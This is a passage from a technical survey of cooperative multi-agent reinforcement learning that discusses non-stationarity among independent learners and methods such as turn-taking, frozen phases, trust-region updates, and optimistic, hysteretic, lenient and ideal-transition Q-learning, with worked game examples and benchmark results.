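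*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) is a large study of where independent learning breaks down. Agents on a square grid all try to reach one goal cell. Each loses 0.005 per step and earns 1 on arrival. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of agent density and grid size (8 by 8 to 32 by 32), with 50 training runs of up to 1,500 episodes for each. Yamaguchi mainly measured how often all agents reached the goal and how much the errors in the Q-learning targets varied during training, and uses this variance as an indicator of *kernel drift*, the change in $\bar P_i^t$ over time.

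The results fall into three regimes. On small, sparsely filled grids, such as a 16-by-16 grid with 16 agents, training was stable and the agents learned to reach the goal together. With 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid, coordination repeatedly emerged and collapsed. On larger or more crowded grids, the agents jammed and almost never all arrived.

It is less clear how much of this is due to drift, because the errors also vary with exploration, rare rewards and the network's own inaccuracy. The agents are also less independent than the title suggests, since they share one network and one replay memory and differ only by an identity number in the input. Yamaguchi removed the identity numbers in a further test and found that the errors varied little and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi takes this as evidence that drift had stopped, but identical agents can still change their common policy,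 which changes each agent's environment. The test shows that differences between agents affect the pattern, but it does not show that drift causes it.

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether data from learning agents are stationary. With the early part of training discarded, a standard statistical test classed 95.7% of the series from a social dilemma as stationary, but only 56.8% of those from a coordination game. So waiting for learning to settle may be enough to get stationary data in some games but not in others.

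The same paper shows that drift can easily be mistaken for interaction. It applied transfer entropy, a measure of whether one agent's past helps predict another's future, to pairs of agents that had never shared an environment. With the early training data included, the method wrongly found influence in practically every pair. The agents' behaviour had changed over the same period, as their exploration declined. Keeping exploration constant cut the false-positive rate from 100% to 23.5%.

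A partner's learning can also undo cooperation that a team has already achieved. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) finds that a cooperative equilibrium collapses once the noise from a partner's learning passes a threshold that depends on the game. Making the agents more cautious lowers this threshold. Suppose two predators earn 1 if they attack together, a lone attacker loses 0.5, and waiting earns 0. If the partner attacks 90% of the time, attacking earns 0.85 on average. But an agent that judges each action by its worst 10% of outcomes expects to lose 0.5 by attacking, so it waits, which gives its partner a reason to stop attacking too.

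## Methods that keep the other agents fixed or slow

An agent's per-agent MDP changes only when its partners update their policies, so a team can make learning easier by controlling when its agents update and by how much. The agents can take turns, hold their policies fixed for long periods, or keep every update small. Most of these methods lead only to a Nash equilibrium, but one finds the team optimum by adding a memory of past results.

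### Taking turns

In independent Q-learning, all agents act and then all of them update their tables. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning*, let only one agent update at a time. Their method, MA2QL, repeats three steps:

1. All agents act, and agent $i$ records the state, its own action, the reward and the next state.
2. Agent $i$ updates its table by Q-learning, while the others leave theirs alone.
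3. After a set number of updates, the turn passes to the next agent.

The agents don't need to see each other's actions, but they have to agree on a schedule.

If each agent found an exact best response on its turn, the earlier proof of improvement in turns would apply. A learner only gets close to a best response, so Su and colleagues work out how long a turn has to be. For value iteration, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ passes if

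$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2R+2\varepsilon) - \ln\big((1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}, \qquad R = \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 73 passes.

If $\varepsilon$ is less than half the gap between the best and second-best actions, the agent still picks the right action. The proof that the team converges to a Nash equilibrium therefore assumes that each agent has a single best action in every state. This assumption can fail in the two-state game, because when both agents play 0 in state 1, their actions in state 0 make no difference. Tiny errors could then keep them switching between equally good actions. Su and colleagues suggest breaking ties by adding a small random amount to the rewards. If this amount is at most $\delta$, it reduces the team's return by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

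The first test of MA2QL used a randomly generated game with 30 states and three agents with five actions each. Independent Q-learning took about 2,000 steps to converge. MA2QL took fewer than 100 and reached a higher return, close to the team optimum. Both methods used the same amount of experience and the same number of updates per agent, because an MA2QL agent made three times as many updates per step during its turn. One pass of value iteration per turn was enough in this game, far fewer than the formula requires.

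Turn length mattered more for a simulated hopping robot controlled by three agents. Turns of 4,000 network updates produced a worse team policy than longer turns did. Taking turns can also slow the start of training. In two of three navigation tasks, independent Q-learning led early, although MA2QL finished higher in all three. In StarCraft, both methods won every battle on an easy map, and MA2QL did better on two harder ones. The neural-network version of MA2QL keeps a replay memory with transitions from earlier turns, so its data still mix several per-agent MDPs and the convergence proof does not cover it.

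Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward*, consider teams whose reward has diminishing returns, such as drones that earn 1 for each object that at least one of them sees. Each agent's actions affect only its own state. The agents choose their policies one after another, and each maximises the reward it adds to what the earlier agents already earn. When the dynamics are known, a single round of these choices guarantees a joint policy with at least half the optimal value.

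The team may get only half of the best possible reward. Suppose drone 1 can watch object A or B, but drone 2 can only watch A. If drone 1 chooses first and picks A, drone 2 adds nothing, and the team earns 1 instead of 2. Letting drone 1 choose again would fix this. The guarantee of at least half does not extend to the climbing game, because its reward does not have diminishing returns. An agent's choice of $a$ adds much more to the reward when its partner also plays $a$.

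### What goes wrong when everyone responds at once

Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2023), in *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which simultaneous best responses diverge and sequential ones converge. Three agents estimate a random number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1. Agent $i$ sees $y_i = x + v_i$, where the noise $v_i$ has variance 0.5, and reports $K_i y_i$. The team wants the average report to be close to $x$, so it minimises

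$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(x - \tfrac13\sum_i K_i y_i\Big)^2\Big] = \Big(1 - \tfrac13\sum_i K_i\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{18}\sum_i K_i^2.$$

Setting the derivative for agent 1 to zero gives its best response, $K_1 = 2 - \tfrac23(K_2+K_3)$, and the other two agents' best responses have the same form. At the optimum, all three agents use $K = 6/7 \approx 0.86$.

Suppose all agents start at 0. If they respond simultaneously, each assumes the others will stay at 0 and picks 2. Each then corrects for the others' overshoot by picking $-0.67$, and the next picks are 2.89 and $-1.85$. The distance from the optimum grows by a factor of $4/3$ each time. If they respond in turn, they pick 2, 0.67 and 0.22 in the first round, and 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45 in the second. In the long run, the error shrinks by a factor of about 0.54 per round. The squared error is a smooth, strictly convex function of the three numbers,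 so responding in turn leads the agents here to the team optimum and not just an equilibrium.

When agents take turns learning, most of them are idle at any given time. Nekoei and colleagues instead let one agent learn at a fast rate while the others learn at a slow one, and rotate the roles after a set number of steps. Setting the slow rate to zero gives turn-taking, and setting it equal to the fast rate gives independent learning. Nekoei and colleagues have no convergence proof for the rates in between.

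They tested this on 12 tasks with Q-learning and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that discourages large changes in the policy. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst and 1 the best result on each task:

| Method | Mean return, all agents at one rate | Mean return, one fast and the rest slow |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0.363 | 0.404 |
| Independent PPO | 0.534 | 0.599 |

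Part of the gain from two-rate Q-learning may come from tuning, because it has three settings to search over and the old version has one. With 50 trials each, the two-rate version still did better on 7 of 10 tasks.

Pure turn-taking only sometimes beat independent Q-learning in these experiments, whereas MA2QL beat it throughout. The number of updates may explain the difference. Su and colleagues gave the learning agent extra updates to make up for the turns it missed, while an agent whose learning rate is set to zero loses those updates without getting any back.

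### Long phases with frozen policies

Agents can also avoid drift without a turn order if they all hold their policies fixed while they learn. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, divide time into long phases. Within a phase, each agent follows a fixed *baseline policy* but occasionally takes a random action, and uses Q-learning to evaluate its own actions. At the end of the phase:

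1. Each agent uses its table to check whether its baseline policy is a best response.
2. If it is, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent switches to a best response with probability $1-\lambda$ and keeps its old policy with probability $\lambda$.
3. Each agent resets its table, and the next phase begins.

The probability $\lambda$, called *inertia*, prevents the agents from switching in step forever. In the left/right game, suppose agent 1 plays left and agent 2 plays right. If both always switched to a best response, they would swap sides and still not match. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the probability that exactly one of them switches in a given phase is 0.5, so they match after two phases on average.

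Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence to equilibrium in *weakly acyclic* games, in which, from any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of strict best responses leads to an equilibrium. Teams are weakly acyclic because each strict best response raises the shared return. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) notes that Markov potential games with finitely many states, which include teams, also have this property.

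The random actions within a phase have to be rare. In the climbing game, suppose both agents have the baseline $b$, which earns 7. Agent 2 responds to a partner that picks uniformly among all three actions with probability $\rho$ and otherwise plays $b$. Against this partner, $b$ earns $7 - 14.7\rho$ on average and $c$ earns $6 - 2.3\rho$. If $\rho$ is above about 0.08, agent 2 will conclude that $c$ is better and leave the equilibrium.

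The method is also slow, since a phase may last thousands of steps and each agent changes its policy at most once per phase. The agents stop as soon as no one can improve alone, so they can stop at $(b,b)$.

### Reaching the team optimum

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, keep the phases but have each agent remember how well it has done. At the end of a phase, an agent computes a score by summing the learned values of its baseline policy over all states. It compares this score with its *aspiration level*, the best score of its last $W$ phases minus a small tolerance. The agent then experiments by picking a completely random policy, with a small probability $e$ if it met its aspiration level and a much larger probability $E$ if it fell short. An agent that does not experiment can update as in Arslan and Yüksel's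 method.

Suppose the agents in the climbing game are at $(b,b)$ and have never earned more than 7. Eventually agent 1 experiments with $a$ and plays it for a whole phase, which gives agent 2 time to learn that its best response is now also $a$. The reward of −30 leaves both agents dissatisfied. If agent 1 then keeps $a$ through inertia while agent 2 switches, the team earns 11. From then on, 7 is below both agents' aspiration levels, so they leave $(b,b)$ quickly if they return to it, but they leave $(a,a)$ only after a rare experiment.

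Unlike best responses alone, the score distinguishes the two equilibria because it compares the returns of different joint policies over time. All agents receive the same reward, so every agent's true score is lower under a suboptimal joint policy than under the team optimum.

Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyse an idealised version in which the agents know when they are at a team optimum. If each of $n$ agents has $N$ deterministic policies, the team leaves an optimum with probability at most $ne$ per phase. From any other joint policy, it jumps to an optimum with probability at least $(E/N)^n$. In the long run, the share of phases spent at an optimum is therefore at least

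$$1 - \frac{n e}{n e + (E/N)^n}.$$

In the climbing game, where $N = 3$ and $n = 2$, the share is at least 98% with $E = 0.3$ and $e = 0.0001$. The real algorithm can get as close as desired to the idealised one if the phases and the memory are long enough.

The memory is limited because the scores are noisy. If an agent remembered its best score forever, one lucky estimate could leave it with an aspiration level that no policy can meet. But the memory must be long enough that the agents have almost certainly visited an optimum within it, or they will become satisfied with something worse.

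The guaranteed chance of jumping to an optimum shrinks very fast as the problem grows. With ten states and three actions, each agent has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ deterministic policies. For two agents and $E = 0.3$, the guaranteed chance per phase is about 1 in 39 billion. Best responses may lead to an optimum much sooner, but the bound doesn't account for them.

One simulation had two agents, two states, three inferior equilibria and one team optimum. With $e = 0.001$ and phases of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, the agents were at the optimum more than 90% of the time. If agents know in advance a score that separates the optimum from everything else, they can use it as a fixed aspiration level. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that with suitable phases the team then settles at an optimum with probability 1.

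### Limited steps in sequence

In MA2QL, each agent needs fresh data on its turn, because the previous agent has changed its policy. HATRPO and HAPPO, which Jakub Kuba and colleagues introduced in 2021, let all agents update in sequence from the same batch of data. They are multi-agent versions of trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO, two methods that limit how much a policy changes in one update.

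Both rely on a way to split the joint advantage among the agents. Let $Q_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m)$ be the joint action value $Q^\pi$ averaged over the actions of agents $m+1$ to $n$. Then $Q_0$ is the state value $V^\pi$ and $Q_n$ is $Q^\pi$ itself, so

$$A^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m, \qquad A_m = Q_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_m) - Q_{m-1}(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. $A_1$ is agent 1's averaged advantage, and $A_2$ is the further gain from agent 2's action given agent 1's. When both agents choose their actions by coin toss in state 1 of the two-state game, the joint action (1,1) has an advantage of 0.75, of which agent 1's action contributes 0.25 and agent 2's contributes 0.5.

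With this split, later agents can take earlier updates into account. In the left/right game with agent 1 on the left and agent 2 on the right, each agent sees a gain of 1 from switching alone. If both switch, they gain nothing. If agent 1 switches first, agent 2's advantage for switching becomes −1, so agent 2 stays.

To prove that the return never falls, start from the standard TRPO bound. It says that the new return is at least the old return, plus the gain predicted from the old policy's advantages and state shares, minus a penalty for moving far. For a product policy, both the gain and the penalty split into one term per agent:

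$$J(\pi') \ge J(\pi) + \sum_{m=1}^{n} \Big[ L_m(\pi'_m) - C\, \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_m(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi'_m(\cdot \mid s)\big) \Big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_m$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $A_m$ when agents 1 to $m-1$ already use their new policies. If agent $m$ keeps its old policy, both terms in its bracket are zero. The maximum of each agent's bracket is therefore at least zero, so if every agent maximises its bracket, the sum is also at least zero.

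With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times the largest advantage, which makes the steps covered by the proof tiny. Practical versions therefore replace the penalty with a looser limit. HATRPO caps the average KL divergence, while HAPPO uses *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

To reuse the data, agent $m$ weights each sample by the probability of the earlier agents' recorded actions under their new policies, divided by the probability under their old ones. If agent 1 raised its probability of gripping low from 0.5 to 0.6, each sample in which it gripped low is weighted by 1.2. With six earlier agents, the combined weight can reach $1.2^6 \approx 3$, so the estimates become noisier in large teams. The agents must also pass these weights on during training and usually share a central estimate of the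 advantage, so they are not independent learners.

### Small steps at the same time

Agents can update simultaneously if the steps are small enough. In a team, simultaneous policy gradient updates are ordinary gradient ascent on the shared return $J$. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, and we ignore the constraints on probabilities, a step of size $\eta \le 1/L$ raises $J$ by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J\|^2$. Since $J$ cannot exceed its maximum $J_{\max}$, the average squared gradient norm over $K$ steps is at most $2(J_{\max}-J_0)/(\eta K)$, where $J_0$ is the initial return.

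The left/right game shows why step size matters. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play left, so that $J = 1 - p - q + 2pq$. At $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, the partial derivatives are −0.8 and 0.8. With a step size of 1, the agents swap to 0.1 and 0.9, then keep swapping, and $J$ never improves. With a step size of 0.1, they move to 0.82 and 0.18, and $J$ rises from 0.18 to 0.30. From this start, the smaller steps lead toward the coin-tossing equilibrium at $p = q = 0.5$, but a small disturbance would push the agents away from it.

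The same reasoning applies to *Markov potential games*, in which a single function of the joint policy, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's value whenever only that agent changes its policy. Games with a shared reward are the simplest case, because their potential is the shared return.

Zhang and colleagues give a convergence rate for the softmax update described earlier, which reweights each action by the exponential of its averaged value. In games with finitely many states and actions, the average squared Nash gap after $K$ rounds is of order $n/K$. Halving the typical gap therefore takes four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of agents doubles the rounds needed. The result assumes exact action values and updates. It guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, so in the 2-by-2 game the team may still earn 1 instead of 2.

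The guarantee can fail if the policies cannot represent the updates. With continuous actions, engineers often use Gaussian policies, which have a single peak. Zhang and colleagues construct a game in which the useful actions lie on either side of zero. Exact updates would gradually put a peak on each side, but a Gaussian policy stays centred on zero and narrows, so the agent almost stops trying the useful actions. Under their assumptions, the chance that all $n$ agents ever succeed together is at most $0.45^n$, or less than 2% for five agents. They propose diffusion models as policies because these can keep several peaks.

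### A bonus for randomness

In their paper on networked teams, Zhang and colleagues remove the inferior local maxima of the return by adding a bonus for randomness. They maximise $J + \iota H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the agents' policies, averaged over states with fixed weights. Entropy is strictly concave, so a large enough $\iota$ makes the whole objective concave, with only one maximum for gradient ascent to find.

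In the 2-by-2 game, $J = 1 - p - q + 3pq$, and the bonus is $\iota\,[h(p) + h(q)]$ with $h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The second derivative of $h$ is at most −4, and the term $3pq$ has a cross-derivative of 3, so the sum of $J$ and the bonus is concave if $4\iota > 3$. With $\iota = 0.8$, the only maximum is at $p = q \approx 0.89$, where the team earns about 1.6, which is less than the optimum of 2 but more than it earns at the inferior equilibrium.

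The bonus reduces the average reward much more when mismatches are heavily penalized. If each mismatch gives a reward of −10 instead of 0, the cross-derivative rises to 23, and the objective is concave only if $\iota > 5.75$. With $\iota = 6$, the maximum is at $p = q \approx 0.70$, where the agents mismatch 42% of the time and receive an average reward of −3.1. Even the inferior equilibrium would give them a reward of 1.

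The theorem guarantees the best value of the regularised objective, but not of $J$. If the bonus were switched off afterwards, a step the theorem does not cover, gradient ascent would continue to $(a,a)$ in both of these examples. Switching it off would not help in Li and colleagues' three-action game, because a strong entropy bonus keeps the agents close to uniform play, where $a_1$ does worse on average than the other two actions.

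The result also requires that the team can get from any state to any other under every policy, and that the effect of its starting state fades quickly. The influence between agents must fade with their distance in the network, and every action must keep a probability of at least some $\delta > 0$. Under these conditions, the gap to the regularised optimum shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by estimation errors. The rate is proportional to $\delta^2$, so convergence can be very slow if some actions are rare. Zhang and colleagues call the bonus "a remedy rather than a universal fix".

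### Independent PPO in recent benchmarks

Researchers usually compare independent PPO with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), which clips in the same way but trains a central critic, a value estimate that can use information from all agents. The agents don't need the critic after training.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, compared the two with ten training runs per scenario, separate networks for each agent and tuned settings. Going by the median difference in return, the central critic was ahead in 29 of 32 scenarios:

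| Benchmark | Scenarios | Central critic ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Particle navigation and signalling | 3 | 3 |
| Battles modelled on StarCraft | 12 | 11 |
| Simulated robots | 5 | 5 |
| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 10 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 |

Some of these leads are very small, such as a median difference of 0.009 on one battle map. The largest gaps were in robot control, including 3,488 points for a simulated ant whose legs are divided among four agents.

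*CoRe-MARL* (2026) reports that MAPPO did much better than independent PPO when agents redistributed resources between service centres, with average rewards of −5.68 and −17.81 respectively over the last 100 training episodes. Independent PPO still improved on its initial policy, so its agents could learn while their partners were also learning.

Sun and colleagues argue that independent PPO works well because it limits policy change. If every agent's update stays within a limit that shrinks as the team grows, the joint policy changes little and the return cannot fall. Nekoei and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't extend to independent Q-learning, which has no such limit. Independent PPO did better than independent Q-learning in their tests, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

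Other results suggest that clipping is only part of the explanation. MAPPO and independent PPO both clip, so clipping cannot account for MAPPO's lead. Clipping also does not seem to remove all the harm from drift, since slowing the partners down further helped independent PPO in Nekoei and colleagues' tests. Across their four groups of tasks, the slowdown closed between 16% and 58% of the gap to the best centrally trained method. The rest of the gap may come from the extra information that a central critic uses.

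The drift bounds also give no guarantee at the settings people use. Tessera and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and clipped at 10% or 20%. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a single partner changes each action's probability by up to 10% of its old value. The L1 change in the partner's policy, $D$, is then at most 0.1, and the bound on the change in return, $D/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, is 500, although the return can never exceed 100. To guarantee a change in return of at most 1, the partner's policy could move by only 0.0002 in L1 distance per update.

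## Methods that replace the average

Making the partners' policies change more slowly makes an agent's average more stable, but the agent still rates each action by its average reward under the partners' current behaviour, including their mistakes and exploration. The team can therefore still settle on a suboptimal joint policy. To avoid this, an agent can replace the average with the best case over its partners' actions, learn separate values for different partner behaviour, or take into account how its partners would respond to a change in its own policy.

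### Taking the maximum

The simplest replacement for the average is the maximum:

$$Q_i^{\max}(s,a_i) = \max_{a_{-i}} Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

In the climbing game, this gives agent 1 values of 11, 7 and 5 for $a$, $b$ and $c$, whereas $c$ had the highest average against a uniform partner. Agent 2's values are 11, 7 and 6. Both agents now prefer $a$, and the team earns 11.

An agent can learn this maximum without seeing its partners' actions. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced distributed Q-learning, in which an agent raises its table entries but never lowers them:

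$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s',a_i') - Q_i(s,a_i), \qquad Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0 \\ Q_i(s,a_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This works when rewards and transitions are deterministic. If every entry starts at or below its maximum, no entry can exceed its maximum, because the target after the joint action $a$ is at most $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') = Q^*(s,a)$, which is at most $Q_i^{\max}(s,a_i)$. The entry moves towards its maximum whenever the partners happen to play the best reply to $a_i$, and other replies cannot lower it.

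The partners' action probabilities affect only how fast the agent learns, so changes in them do no harm as long as every joint action keeps occurring. In the earlier run of the two-state game, two exploratory moves by agent 1 made its partner abandon action 1. A partner that used distributed Q-learning would ignore both low results and keep its value of 4.74.

However, the agents have to find the best joint action by chance before they can learn its value, which can take a long time in a large team.

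The maximum is also misleading if the partners never learn to choose the actions it assumes. In the two-state game with the option to quit, an optimistic agent would keep playing with a partner that picks its actions by coin toss, although quitting would earn more.

If there are several optimal joint actions, the agents need a way to choose the same one. In the penalty game, $a$ and $c$ both have a maximum of 10, so agents that break ties at random match only half the time. Under Lauer and Riedmiller's rule, an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest value. Suppose both agents currently play $b$, exploration takes them to $(a,a)$, and they use $\alpha = 1$. Both see the reward of 10 at the same step, so both switch to $a$. If they later discover $(c,c)$, it only ties with $(a,a)$, so neither agent switches.

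### Mistaking luck for good teamwork

Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, while another always gives 5. The first action's average reward is only 1. But with $\alpha = 1$, a distributed Q-learner sets that action's value to 10 the first time it receives the 10, which happens within 22 tries with probability 90%. From then on, the agent prefers it to the action that always gives 5. The update ignores low rewards on the assumption that a partner's mistake caused them, so it also ignores those caused by chance in the environment.

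Matignon and colleagues measured the effect in their survey of independent learners, using a version of the climbing game in which the reward for $(b,b)$ is 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average reward for $(b,b)$ is still 7, so $(a,a)$ is still optimal. The success rate of distributed Q-learning fell from 100% to 7%.

A milder form of optimism can have the same problem. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses exponentials of values, $e^{\kappa V}$, which give good outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. Its decentralised version of the Bellman equation holds only for deterministic transitions. With $\kappa = 1$, an exponential average would give the gamble above a value of $\ln(0.1\,e^{10} + 0.9) \approx 7.7$, still more than 5.

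### Hysteretic and lenient learners

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning* (2007), proposed using a step size $\alpha$ when $\delta$ is positive and a smaller step size $\beta$ when it is negative. This is a compromise between distributed Q-learning ($\beta = 0$) and ordinary Q-learning ($\beta = \alpha$).

If an action pays $H$ with probability $p$ and $L$ otherwise, its value settles roughly where rises and falls balance:

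$$\alpha\, p\,(H - Q) = \beta\,(1-p)\,(Q - L)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the estimated value of the gamble settles at about 5.3, just above the sure 5. With $\beta = 0.02$ it settles at about 3.6, so the agent correctly chooses the sure 5. In the climbing game with a uniform partner, the same calculation with $\beta = 0.01$ gives agent 1 values of 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The agent therefore initially prefers $a$, although it still gives some weight to the penalties.

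With these step sizes, hysteretic learners reached the optimum in 99.5% of 3,000 trials of the climbing game and 99.8% of trials of the penalty game with $k = -100$. When two predators hunted a randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid, hysteretic learners caught it as often as a central Q-learner did, with 48,510 table entries per agent instead of 242,550. In a harder hunt with four predators that saw only part of the grid, ordinary independent learners had no useful strategy after ten million steps. Hysteretic learners reached 115 captures per 1,000 steps.

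The later survey also tested a fully random climbing game, in which every joint action has two equally likely rewards:

| Method | Fixed rewards | Only $(b,b)$ random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 58% |

Recursive FMQ ("frequency maximum Q-value") values each action by a weighted mean of its average reward and its highest reward, where the weight on the highest is how often it occurs. A gamble that averages 1 and pays 10 a tenth of the time gets a value of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$, so the agent takes a sure 5 instead. The method works only in games with a single state.

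Lenient learners change their optimism over time. At first they ignore most low rewards, because their partners are still exploring and cause most of the bad results. Each action has a temperature that falls whenever the agent takes that action, and the agent ignores fewer low rewards as the temperature drops. An agent that ignores negative updates with probability $\ell$ behaves on average like a hysteretic learner with $\beta = (1-\ell)\alpha$. With $\ell = 0.9$ the agent values the gamble at about 5.3, and as $\ell$ falls to zero this estimate falls to the correct value of 1.

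Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, use differential equations to map which starting policies lead lenient agents to the optimum and which lead them to a worse outcome. Suppose a lenient agent tries each action $N$ times against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, and keeps only the best reward. In the three-action game from Li and colleagues, the optimal action $a_1$ has an expected score of $8 - 20\,(2/3)^N$. With $N = 1$, $a_1$ scores −5.33 and $a_2$ scores −2, so the agent prefers $a_2$. With $N = 5$, $a_1$ scores 5.37 and $a_2$ scores 5.16, so the agent prefers the optimal action.

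The agents must stay lenient long enough for their partners to settle on good actions. If they become strict too early, their estimates return to the ordinary average. Matignon and colleagues left lenient learners out of their experiments because the schedules for leniency and exploration depend on each other and are hard to tune. Wei and Luke later extended the method to games with many states and report that their version, LMRL2, usually requires tuning at most one setting. In their comparison, it was in the top rank more often than any other method.

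*Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses neural networks and applies leniency to the negative updates that an agent draws from its replay memory. In tasks where agents carry objects together, including some with random rewards, lenient agents were more likely than hysteretic ones to reach the optimal policy.

### Learning on ideal transitions

Jiang and Lu, in *I2Q* (2022), change the transitions that the agent learns from. For each of its actions, agent $i$ asks which state would follow if the others gave the best possible reply:

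$$P_i^*(s' \mid s,a_i) = P\big(s' \mid s,a_i,\pi_{-i}^*(s,a_i)\big), \qquad \pi_{-i}^*(s,a_i) = \arg\max_{a_{-i}} Q^*(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

These *ideal transitions* do not depend on the partners' current policies, so they stay fixed while the agents learn. Q-learning on them converges to $Q_i^{\max}$. If there is only one optimal joint policy, each agent's best action is its part of that policy.

To find the ideal transitions without knowing $Q^*$ or seeing the others' actions, the agent learns the value of moving from one state to the next:

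$$Q^{ss}(s,s') = r(s,s') + \gamma \max_{s''} Q^{ss}(s',s'')$$

The maximum is over states that can follow $s'$. This equation contains no actions, so old data remain valid however much the partners have changed. Among the next states it has seen after taking $a_i$ in $s$, the agent picks the one with the highest $Q^{ss}$ and uses it in its Q-learning target.

Since the reward here depends only on the two states, the two-state game needs an extra state $0^+$, which the team enters after earning the reward and which otherwise works like state 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving from state 0 to state 1 has a value of 4.74 and staying in state 0 has a value of 4.26. Agent 1 has seen both outcomes after playing action 1 in state 0, so it learns from the move to state 1, but after playing action 0 it has only ever stayed in state 0. Its values are therefore 4.74 for action 1 and 4.26 for action 0, whatever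 its partner has been doing.

The convergence proof assumes a deterministic environment, a single optimal joint policy and agents that see the full state. Jiang and Lu relax the second assumption by adding a small random reward of at most $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ to each transition and keeping it fixed. This makes exact ties unlikely and lowers the return by at most $\varepsilon$. All agents must use the same random rewards, or they may break ties in different ways.

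Randomness in the environment is harder to deal with. Let $p$ be the lowest probability, over all states and actions, that the best reply really leads to the next state the agent has picked. If rewards span a range of 1, the error in the agent's values is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 0.9 for $p = 0.99$ and 5.3 for $p = 0.9$. For comparison, no return can exceed 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In large problems, a neural network predicts the next state. Its training rewards a high $Q^{ss}$ but penalises distance from the states the agent observed, which discourages it from predicting states reached only by rare luck. With too little weight on $Q^{ss}$, I2Q got stuck at local optima, and with too much, the network predicted unreachable states.

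Jiang and Lu tested I2Q on 100 random games of each length from three to six stages. I2Q converged to the optimum, but independent Q-learning did not. More exploration made I2Q learn faster but made independent Q-learning worse. When the other agents explore, they distort the average that independent Q-learning uses, but they only add to the outcomes that I2Q can choose from.

In another test, two to five agents moved along a line and received a reward of 1 per step if all were close to the centre. A wider region farther out gave at most 0.3, and the space between gave no reward. Independent learners got only 0.3, while I2Q found the centre. In the three-agent version, I2Q still found the centre every time when random disturbances were up to 30% as large as an agent's own move, but not at 40% or 50%.

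Zhu and colleagues use the same idea in MaxMax Q-learning, but without $Q^{ss}$. Each agent learns the range of next states that can follow its action, samples several states from this range and learns from the one with the highest value. If every sample is reachable and the values are exact, the result can fall below the ideal value but never exceed it. The method matched or beat the alternatives in many of their tests.

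### Labelling old experience

A replay memory mixes data from different partner policies, but the agent can separate them if each transition has a label that indicates when it happened. Foerster and colleagues call this label a *fingerprint*. It only needs to distinguish the partner policies that produced the data in the memory, not describe every possible one. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the fingerprint as the training iteration and the exploration rate, which the agent's network takes as extra inputs.

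In the earlier example where robot 2 changed its grip, fingerprints would let robot 1 learn separate success rates before and after the change, and now use the later ones.

A fingerprint corrects for stale data but does not make the agent optimistic. Within each period, the agent still learns an average over its partners' actions, so relative overgeneralisation remains. The agent also has to know its partners' exploration rates. This is easy if they all follow one schedule, but an independent learner may not have this information.

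### Inferring the context

Li and colleagues combine labels with optimism in a method called Dynamics-Aware Context (DAC). The agent infers the label from its own recent experience, so it needs no information from its partners. DAC has four parts:

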